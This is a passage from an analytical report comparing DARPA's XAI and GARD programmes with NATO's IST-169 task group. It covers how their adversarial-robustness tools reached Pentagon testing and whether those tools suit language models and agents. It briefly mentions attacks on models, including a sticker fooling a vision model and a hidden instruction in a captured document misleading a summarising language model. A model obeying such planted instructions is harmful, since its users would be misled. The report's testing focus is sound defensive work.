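| | XAI | GARD | IST-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call or proposal | August 2016 | February 2019 | Not known |
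| Work begins | May 2017 | December 2019 (planned) | Not known |
| Early public output | Experiments, by 2019 | Tools, December 2021 | Survey, 2021 |
| Work ends | 2021 | Fiscal year 2024 | Not known |
| Pentagon test programme takes it up | By February 2024 | 2023 | No documented use |
| Notable AI at the start | Image classifiers, game-playing programs | The same, and the first fluent language models | Not known |
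| Notable AI at the end | GPT-3 | ChatGPT and its rivals | GPT-3, when the survey appeared |

GARD took a little under three years to go from its call to public tools, and another one or two years to reach JATIC. XAI took up to seven and a half years to go from its call to CDAO's list. Part of the difference is luck, because XAI ended in 2021, before CDAO existed, and its toolkit needed other support until a suitable host appeared. GARD was still running when JATIC began, so Two Six could move from one customer to the other without losing its team.

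IST-169's delay cannot be calculated without a start date. If the group kept to the STO's three-year limit, it began no earlier than 2018, because it was still active in 2021. Its survey would then have taken less than four years, similar to GARD's tools but at far lower cost. After their first meeting, members could also have begun to use at home what they had learned, which would be harder to do with a half-finished testbed outside a laboratory.

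AI changed faster than any of these projects did. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, a month after XAI's teams started work. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, two days after DARPA issued the GARD call. ChatGPT had been out for almost two years when GARD ended.

### Which results still apply

In July 2025 CDAO announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop AI agents for military work. The tools it had received from DARPA were designed mainly for images. Kitware describes its toolkit as focused on computer vision, and Armory's developers give image labelling and object detection as their examples. The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

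The tools are still useful for systems that use cameras. A drone that searches for tanks will probably use a vision model for years to come, and a sticker can still fool that model. The tools are much less useful to an officer who uses a language model to summarise intelligence reports.

For her, the testing methods transfer better than the software. GARD's sequence of steps, which ends with an attack adapted to the defence, suits a language model as well as a classifier. IST-169's six conditions also apply. For example, an Estonian report might fall outside the model's training data, and a hidden instruction in a captured document would be an adversarial action.

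The guidebook also describes metamorphic testing, a technique for cases when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. Reordering the paragraphs of a report, for example, should leave the facts in its summary the same. Changing "three tanks" to "five tanks" should change the number in the summary and little else. The tester doesn't need a perfect summary for comparison, and thousands of such tests can run automatically. The technique comes from ordinary software engineering, and the guidebook cites a 2011 paper on it that predates all the projects in this comparison.

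Agents are harder to test because their mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent plans a supply convoy in 20 steps and, under attack, gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will complete the whole plan correctly only 82 per cent of the time:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A robust accuracy of 99 per cent would be excellent for a classifier, which gives one answer at a time. SAIL-ON's tests covered whole games, which makes them a better model for testing agents. But CDAO's list of test tools includes Armory and the Toolbox, while no similar public record links SAIL-ON's software to JATIC.

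### Whether everything depends on a buyer

Arguably, neither NATO's way of working nor DARPA's matters much unless some office tests AI systems and buys them based on the results. Armory, the GARD testbed, is good evidence for this. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, and work on the original testbed stopped. Only the version that JATIC paid for survived. IST-169 had no such customer, and its survey has no documented use.

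The Toolbox has far more downloads than Armory, though it doesn't depend on one testing office. IBM started it in 2018, before GARD, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat's *When is ART useful*. Even with JATIC's support, Armory's public releases did not continue for more than a year. An office can also adopt only tools that already exist, and JATIC could move quickly in 2023 because DARPA had already paid for a working testbed.

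The sceptic's argument is more convincing about the power to require tests than about having an office. CDAO offers its tools to the rest of the Pentagon, but programmes can apparently use their own instead. The February 2025 guidebook cites a 2023 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found no AI-specific guidance for buying major systems that contain AI. In that position, CDAO, like a NATO task group, can produce something useful but then has to hope that people with budgets take an interest.

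Making Armory's tests compulsory would carry the same risks as a single NATO measure of robustness. A rule that required an independent attack, without naming the software, would probably stay useful for longer.

### What would have happened anyway

A citation shows only that one text refers to another. IST-169's survey reversed the meaning of a passage it quoted, but that citation adds as much to a citation count as an accurate one. A claim that research transitioned to a recipient is better evidence of use, but it does not show what the recipient would have done without that research.

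The Toolbox would exist without DARPA, though perhaps with fewer datasets and weaker evaluation methods. Armory probably would not exist, since Two Six built it for GARD, but CDAO could have hired a company to write something similar in 2022. JATIC could find useful tools outside DARPA, as it did with its software for realistic disturbances.

Ideas are even harder to trace than software. The February 2025 guidebook describes LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single decision to show what influenced it. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016, before XAI's teams had started work. The guidebook also cites a 2017 article on runtime assurance, published the year DARPA announced Assured Autonomy. Later in 2025, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* included adversarial testing and runtime assurance among its methods. DARPA's programmes may have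 helped both methods gain acceptance, but researchers were working on them before the programmes began.

The research may have had a large effect on practice that download counts and lists of tools would not show. GARD paid for years of work by university researchers, some of whom may now advise companies or the armed forces. Members of a NATO task group may have stopped their ministries from buying bad systems.

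CDAO could measure part of its influence fairly cheaply. It could give JATIC's tools to a random half of the Pentagon's test teams a year before the rest, and compare how many serious faults each half found before a system entered service.
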